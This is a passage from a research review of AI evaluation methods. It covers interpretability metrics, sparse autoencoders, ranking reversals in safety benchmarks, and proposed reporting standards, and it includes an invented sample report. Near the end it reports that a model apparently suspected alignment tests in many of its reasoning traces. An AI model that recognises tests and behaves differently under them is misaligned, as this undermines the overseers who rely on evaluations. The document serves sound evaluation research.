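The faithfulness score is the negative of the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the intact model's probability for an answer and q is the circuit's. A circuit that matches the model's probabilities exactly scores 0. The score misranks two circuits of equal size if it is higher for the one with worse behaviour.

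A misranking can arguably favour the circuit that is closer to the model. For example, if the intact model gives one answer 55% and another 45%, a circuit that gives them 49% and 51% picks the wrong answer but has a divergence of only 0.007, while a circuit that gives them 95% and 5% picks the right answer but has a divergence of 0.69. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ in this way, and ask how often the difference leads to a choice with substantially worse behaviour.

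### How often faithfulness picks the worse circuit

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues swapped some of each published circuit's components for others, from a single component up to 75% of them, keeping the circuit the same size. The table shows the share of pairs of edited circuits that each kind of replacement misranked. The number in brackets is the average loss from an error, in percentage points of behaviour.

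| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (choosing the right name) | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than (completing a later year) | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym (predicting its letters) | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Misranked pairs are discordant pairs, so Kendall's tau between faithfulness and behaviour can be at most one minus twice the misranking rate. For Greater-Than with zero ablation, this upper limit is −0.07, which is no better than choosing circuits at random. On the ten artificial models, the misranking rate ranged from 0.7% to 16.3% with resampling ablation and reached 70.2% with zero ablation.

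The second experiment used circuits from four automated discovery methods. ACDC removes connections step by step, EAP estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, EAP-IG refines that estimate, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task and compared only circuits from the same method. The results for the four language-model tasks follow.

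| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The resampling results are less alarming than the error rates suggest. Half of those 959 errors meant a loss of no more than 0.67 points, or about two answers in 300, and only 36 meant a loss of 5 points or more. With 100 test prompts, noise could easily produce differences of 0.67 points. Runs of the same method often yield circuits of similar quality, so many pairs are near ties. With zeros, 506 of 2,192 errors meant a loss of at least 5 points, and losses that large are much harder to attribute to noise.

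The behaviour score uses resampling, so some disagreement with the mean and zero scores is expected. Someone who trusted zeros more could blame the behaviour score. InterpBench partly answers this objection because its mechanisms are known. In one of its models, the known mechanism reproduced 99.89% of the answers. With zeros, it still got a lower faithfulness score than a worse circuit in 71.7% of comparisons, and those circuits were on average 61 points worse.

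No replacement was the worst on every task. On IOI, faithfulness misranked the published circuit and ACDC's circuits in all 30 comparisons when the replacements were averages, and in none with resampling or zeros. On Greater-Than, it misranked them in all 30 with zeros and in none with resampling or averages. Running these comparisons on only one of the two tasks would therefore have missed the replacement that failed on the other.

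Geng and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the altered signals that reach the circuit. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 points and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. This is good evidence that the altered signals contributed to those errors. But they tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and tested only misranked pairs, so the result doesn't show that restoring signals would make faithfulness more accurate overall. Doing so might also make correct rankings wrong.

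### Comparing the discovery methods

Geng and colleagues compared circuits within each method, but their published averages also allow an illustrative comparison between methods. The table shows how well each method's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour.

| Method | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring | Acronym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 90.5% | 95.8% | 27.9% | 84.3% |
| EAP-IG | 98.1% | 99.7% | 34.5% | 83.0% |
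| ACDC | 94.7% | 98.7% | 36.0% | 85.5% |
| Edge-SP | 85.6% | 99.8% | 37.2% | 33.1% |

Edge-SP comes first on two tasks and last on the other two. It leads EAP by 4 points on Greater-Than and trails it by 5 on IOI. Kendall's W for the four rankings is 0.18, slightly below the 0.25 expected if the rankings were unrelated, but four methods and four tasks are far too few for a firm conclusion. The Acronym averages are especially weak evidence because three of the methods produced only four to six different circuits on that task.

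EAP-IG ranks first on all ten InterpBench tasks, sometimes by a tiny margin, but on the language-model tasks it ranks first only on IOI. InterpBench, where the correct answers are known, is therefore an uncertain guide to which method works best on ordinary models.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Researchers often rank sparse autoencoders by how easily a language model can describe their features. One language model writes a description of a feature, such as "mentions of legal contracts", and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. More accurate predictions give a higher score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how stable these scores are for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using four metrics that differ in what the second language model must predict.

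The researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score. When only the random draw of example texts changed, the values ranged from −0.08 to 0.35, so reliability was poor on every metric. When only the wording of the description changed, three of the metrics reached 0.65 to 0.93, while the fourth, fuzzing, stayed below 0.27. On three metrics, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance.

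Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparisons of autoencoder designs may reflect the procedure rather than the design, because choices in the procedure explain more variance than the design does. The feature scores alone do not support so strong a conclusion, because designs are ranked by averages over many features, and instability in individual features largely cancels out in an average. For instance, Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. The ranking could reverse only if changing the texts affected some designs differently from others, and the variance comparison has no separate term for that interaction.

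Comparing the designs directly, with the procedure fixed, is more informative. On Pythia, the Matryoshka design trailed the standard one by 0.44 standard deviations on the simulation metric and 0.10 on purity, and led by 0.01 on fuzzing. With 100 to 267 features per condition, the simulation gap is probably real, but the other two are indistinguishable from zero. The standard design therefore loses its lead when the metric changes, but the data don't establish a reversal.

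Studies that test methods on data unlike their training data also give clearer evidence of leads shrinking or persisting than of leads reversing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared logistic regression on a model's raw activity with classifiers trained on autoencoder features. The eight test datasets contained unfamiliar examples, such as texts in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression on raw activity generally did better.

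*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared linear probes with sparse autoencoder features at detecting whether a question is answerable. On familiar data, the probes were correct about 90% of the time and the best autoencoder features about 80%. On one unfamiliar dataset, a few of those features matched the probe. This result has limited practical use because someone who needs a detector has to know in advance which features will work on new data.

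The top-ranked method may also depend on which methods a study includes. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), linear probes and sparse autoencoders both failed on new combinations of familiar concepts, but sparse coding, which computes the active features separately for each input, succeeded.

### What an invariance test would need

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tested interpretability methods for configural, metric and scalar invariance. The closest work covers parts of the problem. A study by Tomsett and others, cited by Shanklin and colleagues, applied psychometric reliability tests to metrics for heatmaps and found that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports a confirmatory factor analysis of people's ratings of explanations. The ratings were reliable, but the six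 qualities they were meant to measure overlapped too much to count as separate.

The main obstacle is that Klein and colleagues have at most 17 methods, some of which work only on certain kinds of model or data. Comparing the same methods in two regimes on 11 faithfulness metrics would mean analysing 22 scores per method. With fewer methods than scores, the covariance matrix has no inverse, which the standard maximum-likelihood analysis requires. Using four metrics would solve that problem, but 17 methods would still be far too few for reliable estimates.

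An invariance test could use individual circuits instead of methods as its units, since Geng and colleagues have 120 to 180 edited circuits for most tasks. Different tasks have different circuits, so an ordinary multi-group test would apply. It would show whether the metrics measure circuits the same way across tasks, but not whether a ranking of discovery methods is fair. Like AI models from one family, the circuits are also not independent, because they are edited copies of the same original.

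The test would also need at least four metrics that measure the same quality. Geng and colleagues used three, the divergence score and two metrics based on the gap between right and wrong answers, one in probabilities and the other in the model's raw scores. A one-trait model with only three metrics has as many parameters as there are variances and correlations to explain. It therefore fits almost any data perfectly, so the configural step can't be used to check whether the model is right. The three metrics also come from the same runs of each circuit, so their errors may be correlated.

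The published counts suggest where the metric step might fail. With resampling, the probability gap misranked 2.7% of pairs of edited circuits on Greater-Than and 52.9% on Docstring, while the divergence score misranked 4.4% and 5.6%. If behaviour is a good guide to the trait, the probability gap has a clearly positive loading on Greater-Than and a near-zero or negative loading on Docstring. A negative loading alone would reverse rankings. But the published Docstring circuit reproduced only 34% of the model's answers, so behaviour may be a poor guide on that task.

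Invariance tests cannot settle such doubts, but known mechanisms could help if they are specific enough. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) shows that very different explanations can get the same score when each is compared with one fixed "true" answer. Researchers would also have to decide which models the results should cover. According to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), the field has no coherent theory of when a mechanism found in one model should also appear in another. Without one, it is hard to predict whether a method that ranks first on GPT-2 small will also rank first on a much larger model.

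## Reporting standards that would expose a reversal

Researchers found most of the known reversals by rerunning a benchmark or by reading the raw answers. A reader who has only two published scores can do neither. Several recent proposals would give readers more information, but each would have exposed only some of the reversals.

### SafetyRepro's card for the test settings

Li and colleagues propose a disclosure card, the GRID card, for each combination of model and benchmark. It has six fields.

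1. The value of every setting, including the prompt template, the scoring path, the compression of the model and a digital fingerprint of its weights.
2. The score under those settings.
3. The lowest, average and highest score across a named set of alternative settings.
4. How often the choice of setting changes whether the model passes a threshold that somebody else has fixed.
5. For comparisons, how well the rankings from different settings agree, measured by the average Kendall's tau.
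6. Everything the evaluator did not vary, such as other languages or model sizes.

For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the third field would contain 14.0%, 54.0% and 69.3%. The fourth uses the share of pairs of settings that lead to different verdicts,

2n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p),

where n is the number of settings and p is the share in which the model passes. With a pass mark of 50%, Mistral passes TruthfulQA in 24 of 48 settings, which gives 51%. Two evaluators who chose different settings would disagree about half the time on whether Mistral had passed.

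Readers of the card would have seen that the TruthfulQA rankings were unstable, because the average tau was close to zero. But tau covers all three models at once, so it doesn't show which pair is unstable. The flip rate does, but Li and colleagues left it off the card. A claim that A beats B should include three counts: the settings in which A led, those in which B led, and those in which they tied.

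The card should include even settings that seem purely technical, such as numerical precision. When Li and colleagues remeasured 54 of their scores at 16-bit instead of four-bit precision, the typical score moved by 1.7 points, but one moved by 20.7. The order of the three models changed in one of 18 comparisons. The card should also name the evaluation package and its version, since three packages gave Qwen very different scores under the same nominal settings.

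### Gringras's scorecard for scaffolds

The Scaffold Safety Scorecard, which Gringras designed for model cards, starts with a table of safety rates, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each configuration, such as direct answers or map-reduce. Comparing the tables for DeepSeek and Llama 4 would have exposed their reversal if both developers had used the same scaffolds. The scorecard has no overall index because the estimate of G was too uncertain to justify one.

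The second part is the number needed to harm, a measure from clinical trials:

NNH = 1 / |p(scaffold) − p(direct)|.

The number needed to harm (NNH) is the number of questions it takes to produce one extra unsafe answer, about 14 for map-reduce. Because the formula uses an absolute value, it doesn't distinguish harm from improvement. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce made Opus much worse and Llama 4 much better, but their NNHs are 6 and 5. The NNH is also unstable when an effect is small. ReAct's average loss of 0.8 percentage points gives an NNH of 125, and the ends of its confidence interval give 83 and 500. Reporting a signed difference in percentage points would avoid both problems.

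The last part is a methodology stamp, which records whether the researchers registered their plans in advance, hid the models' identities from the graders, checked the labels with a second grader and repeated the analysis under other reasonable choices. According to a policy brief by Gringras, the February version of the study met all four criteria. It would have earned a full stamp even though 2,000 of its answers came from the wrong Gemini model.

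The stamp would also have missed two software errors, which Gringras found by reading the exact prompts and answers. One caused a program to read the pronoun "I" as a chosen option. The other left the answer options out of BBQ prompts sent through three agent frameworks, so no model ever chose "unknown", and the frameworks seemed to have made the models far more biased.

Gringras also wants developers to test both answer formats before release, try at least one scaffold that breaks tasks into parts, and check how many safety instructions reach the separate calls. Publishing scores for both formats would have revealed the possible reversal between GPT-5.2 and Opus on sycophancy. But the comparison depends on how answers are scored. Gringras reported a gap of 16.2 points between formats on BBQ in February and 4.8 points in October, because the multiple-choice score had risen from 83.0% to 94.3%.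 Testing both formats also makes little sense for benchmarks such as HarmBench, whose requests have no answer options.

### Full details of the scorer

Khan and Hadfield-Menell want evaluators to publish everything that turns an answer into a score: the judge model and its version, its settings, the instructions and rubric, any policy text and examples, the scale, the threshold, evidence of accuracy, and the rule for combining results. With these details, readers could have judged whether the AgentHarm rates on xAI's two model cards are comparable.

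A complete description of one scorer doesn't show how another would have ranked the models. Nobody could have predicted from the instructions for Zhang's judge how much rewording a few phrases would change DeepSeek's score. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore also ask for results under alternative scorers and a list of every protocol the evaluator considered.

Gringras's data show that a second scorer can change the direction of a result. A keyword search suggested that a scaffold had made DeepSeek 14.2 points less safe on borderline requests, while a language-model judge found that DeepSeek was 3.6 points safer with the scaffold. Using the keyword search alone would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

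Reports on multiple-choice tests need the same level of detail. Llama 4 often reasons at length before answering, so Gringras's program reads the last answer in a response instead of the first. In one test, this raised Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0% and barely affected the other models. A model card that omitted this rule would hide a choice that raised one model's score by about 16 points.

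Judges also need regular checks, because a judge that was accurate on older models may misclassify the longer, more hedged refusals of newer ones. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest testing judges on answers from current models and reporting their accuracy for each category of harm. A comparison of two models should give the judge's error rate on each model's answers.

### A common format for individual answers

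*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard file format and a public database for evaluation results. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. A record shows who ran the test, whether they built the model, how they accessed it, which settings they used and what the scores mean. An optional companion file holds the individual prompts, answers and scores.

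One field records whether a lower score is better. It would have required whoever entered the AgentDojo results to decide which end of the scale was safe. They could still have decided wrongly, because the automatic validation checks only a record's format.

The companion file is more valuable because other people can use it to run analyses that the evaluator left out. They can use the label for each answer to run a paired test, score copyright prompts separately or look for DIF, and they can apply a different judge to the answers themselves. Anyone who opened such a file for RedSage-Bench would probably have noticed the truncated answers.

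Batzner and colleagues make the companion file optional and accept incomplete records because a stricter format would exclude most existing results. That is sensible for a public archive, but someone making a safety claim already has access to the data and should meet a higher standard.

### Standards and legal duties in December 2026

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Khan and Hadfield-Menell say it requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised protocols and assess the risks. They object that such rules rarely define valid evidence, so developers can largely choose their own prompts, scorers and thresholds. The duty also concerns each model's risks separately, so a developer could apparently fulfil it without checking whether its model outranks a competitor's under a second judge.

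Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to run rigorous, reproducible evaluations and report them to the EU's AI Office. A buyer comparing two published scores may never see those reports.

American guidance is also voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on the first public draft of AI 800-2, a guide to testing language models with benchmarks. The draft, as quoted in a response from Princeton University, focuses on capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. The response recommends that NIST treat reliability as a separate objective alongside accuracy. Gringras notes that neither AI 800-2 nor the AI Act requires evaluators to test both answer formats or to use scaffolds.

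In a companion report on uncertainty, AI 800-3, NIST applied mixed statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three capability benchmarks. These methods often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and they also estimate how difficult each question is and where the variation comes from. Applied to safety scores, they could help separate noise from a real interaction between model and regime. NIST has since moved on to other kinds of test, and in November it opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

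The international network of AI institutes, NAAIMES, completed its first guidance document in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document's rule that evaluators should score all models the same way would prevent some false comparisons (NAAIMES, 2026). But the document excludes refusal tests, agent tests and the interpretation of results, and most of the safety reversals fall into at least one of those areas.

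OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives the most specific advice on comparisons. It separates claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold and how it compares with another model. For a comparison, evaluators should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. If each system runs in its own best setup, the report should state this.

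These rules would prevent reversals that arise because two models ran in different regimes. OpenAI cites the evaluator METR as an example of good practice. When METR expanded its tasks and changed its software, it reported the change and retested the models. The rules require only one shared harness, so they would not reveal that a second one gives the opposite order. OpenAI also leaves open how to evaluate what models tend to do, as opposed to what they can do, and much of the research on reversals concerns tendencies such as bias and sycophancy.

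Educational testing has had stricter norms for years. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014). When an interpretation depends on the difference between two scores, the *Standards* call for the standard error of that difference. They also call for evidence that each reported subscore is reliable, that human graders agree, and that scores have the same meaning for different groups of test-takers. AI evaluators who followed these norms would publish confidence intervals for paired score differences, separate scores for each trait, a check on the judge, and results from differential item functioning (DIF) tests.

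### What each item can reveal

The table compares eight reporting items with the five causes of a reversal. "Yes" means the item can identify the cause, and "partly" means it can narrow the possibilities.

| Reporting item | Noise | Several traits | Items that differ by family | Different regimes | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full configuration | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Repeated runs with paired intervals | Yes | – | – | – | – |
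| At least two scorers | – | Partly | Partly | – | Partly |
| Both answer formats | – | Partly | Partly | – | Partly |
| Scores by trait | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Item-level data | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| DIF results from many models | – | Partly | Yes | – | – |
| Range of ranks, with every model in every regime | – | – | – | Yes | – |

The range of ranks is the most direct way to expose a reversal, but it reveals very little about the cause. Item-level data help with every cause. A second scorer is marked "partly" in the last column because it can rule out changed behaviour when both judges grade the same answers.

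It would also help to report how often each model seems to recognise that it is being tested, although no item identifies changed behaviour with certainty. OpenAI describes an Apollo Research evaluation in which GPT-5.5 had reason to believe that a high score might lead to restrictions. It still answered correctly, but Apollo found clear signs in 52% of its reasoning traces that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. If two models differed widely on this measure, their test ranking would be a weaker guide to how they rank in use.

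### A minimum report for "A is safer than B"

The example below shows what a short report could contain. All of its details and numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In English-language chat, A is safer than B |
| Evaluator | An outside laboratory that published its plan before testing |
| Models | The exact version of each, accessed through its developer's service on 2–6 November |
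| Prompts | 400 direct harmful requests, 400 disguised ones and 200 harmless ones |
| Settings | No standing instructions, or a customer-service prompt; temperature 0.7; no tools |
| Runs | Five answers per prompt in each setting |
| Scorers | Two judges from other developers, with published rubrics; both grade every answer |
| Unreadable answers | 0.3% for A and 0.4% for B, treated as failures |
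| Human check | 300 answers per model, graded without knowing the model; judge 1 was wrong on 4% of A's and 5% of B's |
| Item-level data | Labels public; prompts and answers available to auditors |
| Not tested | Other languages, agents, multiple choice, DIF |

The results are differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. A positive number means that A did better.

| Regime | Refusing direct requests | Refusing disguised requests | Answering harmless requests |
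|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions, judge 1 | +6 (3 to 9) | −7 (−11 to −3) | −5 (−9 to −1) |
| No instructions, judge 2 | +5 (2 to 8) | −5 (−9 to −1) | −5 (−9 to −1) |
| Customer-service prompt, judge 1 | +4 (1 to 7) | −2 (−6 to 2) | −6 (−10 to −2) |
| Customer-service prompt, judge 2 | +4 (1 to 7) | −3 (−7 to 1) | −5 (−9 to −1) |

A refuses direct requests more often in all four regimes, but the claim fails because A also refuses more harmless requests and B is clearly better at resisting disguised requests when there are no standing instructions. The report supports a narrower claim, that A is stricter than B with direct requests. With 12 comparisons, the evaluator should widen the intervals before relying on the smaller gaps.

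An overall score would have hidden this. If both kinds of harmful request counted equally, A's lead would range from −0.5 to +1 point across the four regimes, which would look like a near tie between similar models. If three-quarters of the prompts were direct requests, A would lead by 2.75 points in the first regime, and its developer could have published only that figure.

### Objections to fuller reporting

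Cost is a weak objection to these standards for ordinary chat benchmarks. The invented report needs 20,000 answers, and the second judge adds none because it grades the same text. Li and colleagues' software took about seven minutes per configuration, so their 612 scores would have taken about three days on a consumer graphics card, or nine days if the seven minutes covered only one run of each configuration. Gringras rates the cost of testing both formats as low and the cost of testing scaffolds as medium, but gives no prices.

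Agent tests can use far more tokens. In one cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI cites, the UK's AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and raising the budget from 10 million had improved performance by as much as 59%. At that limit, one attempt in each of 48 configurations could use 4.8 billion tokens. Evaluators will have to test agents in only a few configurations, preferably those that resemble how customers will use the model.

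If the prompts are published, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a file of successful jailbreaks could help attackers. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or new tasks where possible. NIST has started a programme that keeps its test data hidden from models until they are tested, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, although its first tests cover models that process images as well as text.

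An evaluator can keep prompts secret and still report item-level results by publishing a code number for each prompt, its category and the label each model received. These data are enough for paired tests, scores by trait and DIF tests. Only an auditor with the full text could find a mistranslated prompt or a refusal that the judge had misread, so the public would have to trust the auditor on those points.

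Selective reporting is harder to prevent. If two models are equally good and each regime favours one of them at random, a developer who tries five independent regimes has a 97% chance of finding at least one in which its model leads. Li and colleagues acknowledge a company could fill in their card honestly and still choose a flattering set of alternatives. They suggest a stronger version would need an authority other than the company making the claim.

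Publishing the plan before testing also helps, but no plan covers everything. Gringras listed 29 choices that could affect the analysis. The main check varied three of them, in 18 combinations, and a broader check varied nine, in 384. When two competitors' models are compared, the simplest safeguard may be to let each developer choose one regime and have an outsider test both models under both regimes.

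No single developer has enough models to run informative DIF tests. Two models are far too few to show that a prompt is biased against one model family, and even the HarmBench audit's 81 models supported only limited conclusions about individual prompts. It makes more sense for benchmark maintainers to run these tests on pooled results and publish a list of suspect items. Each developer could then report its score with and without them. A shared database such as *Every Eval Ever* could supply the data, but only for models that answered the same prompts in comparable regimes.

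Finally, a report may expose a reversal that nobody can explain. If model A leads under one judge and model B leads under another, a hospital still has to choose between them. Neither lead is a good reason to choose a model, but the hospital can pay people to grade the answers on which the judges disagree. It would not have known which answers to check if the developers had published only one score each.
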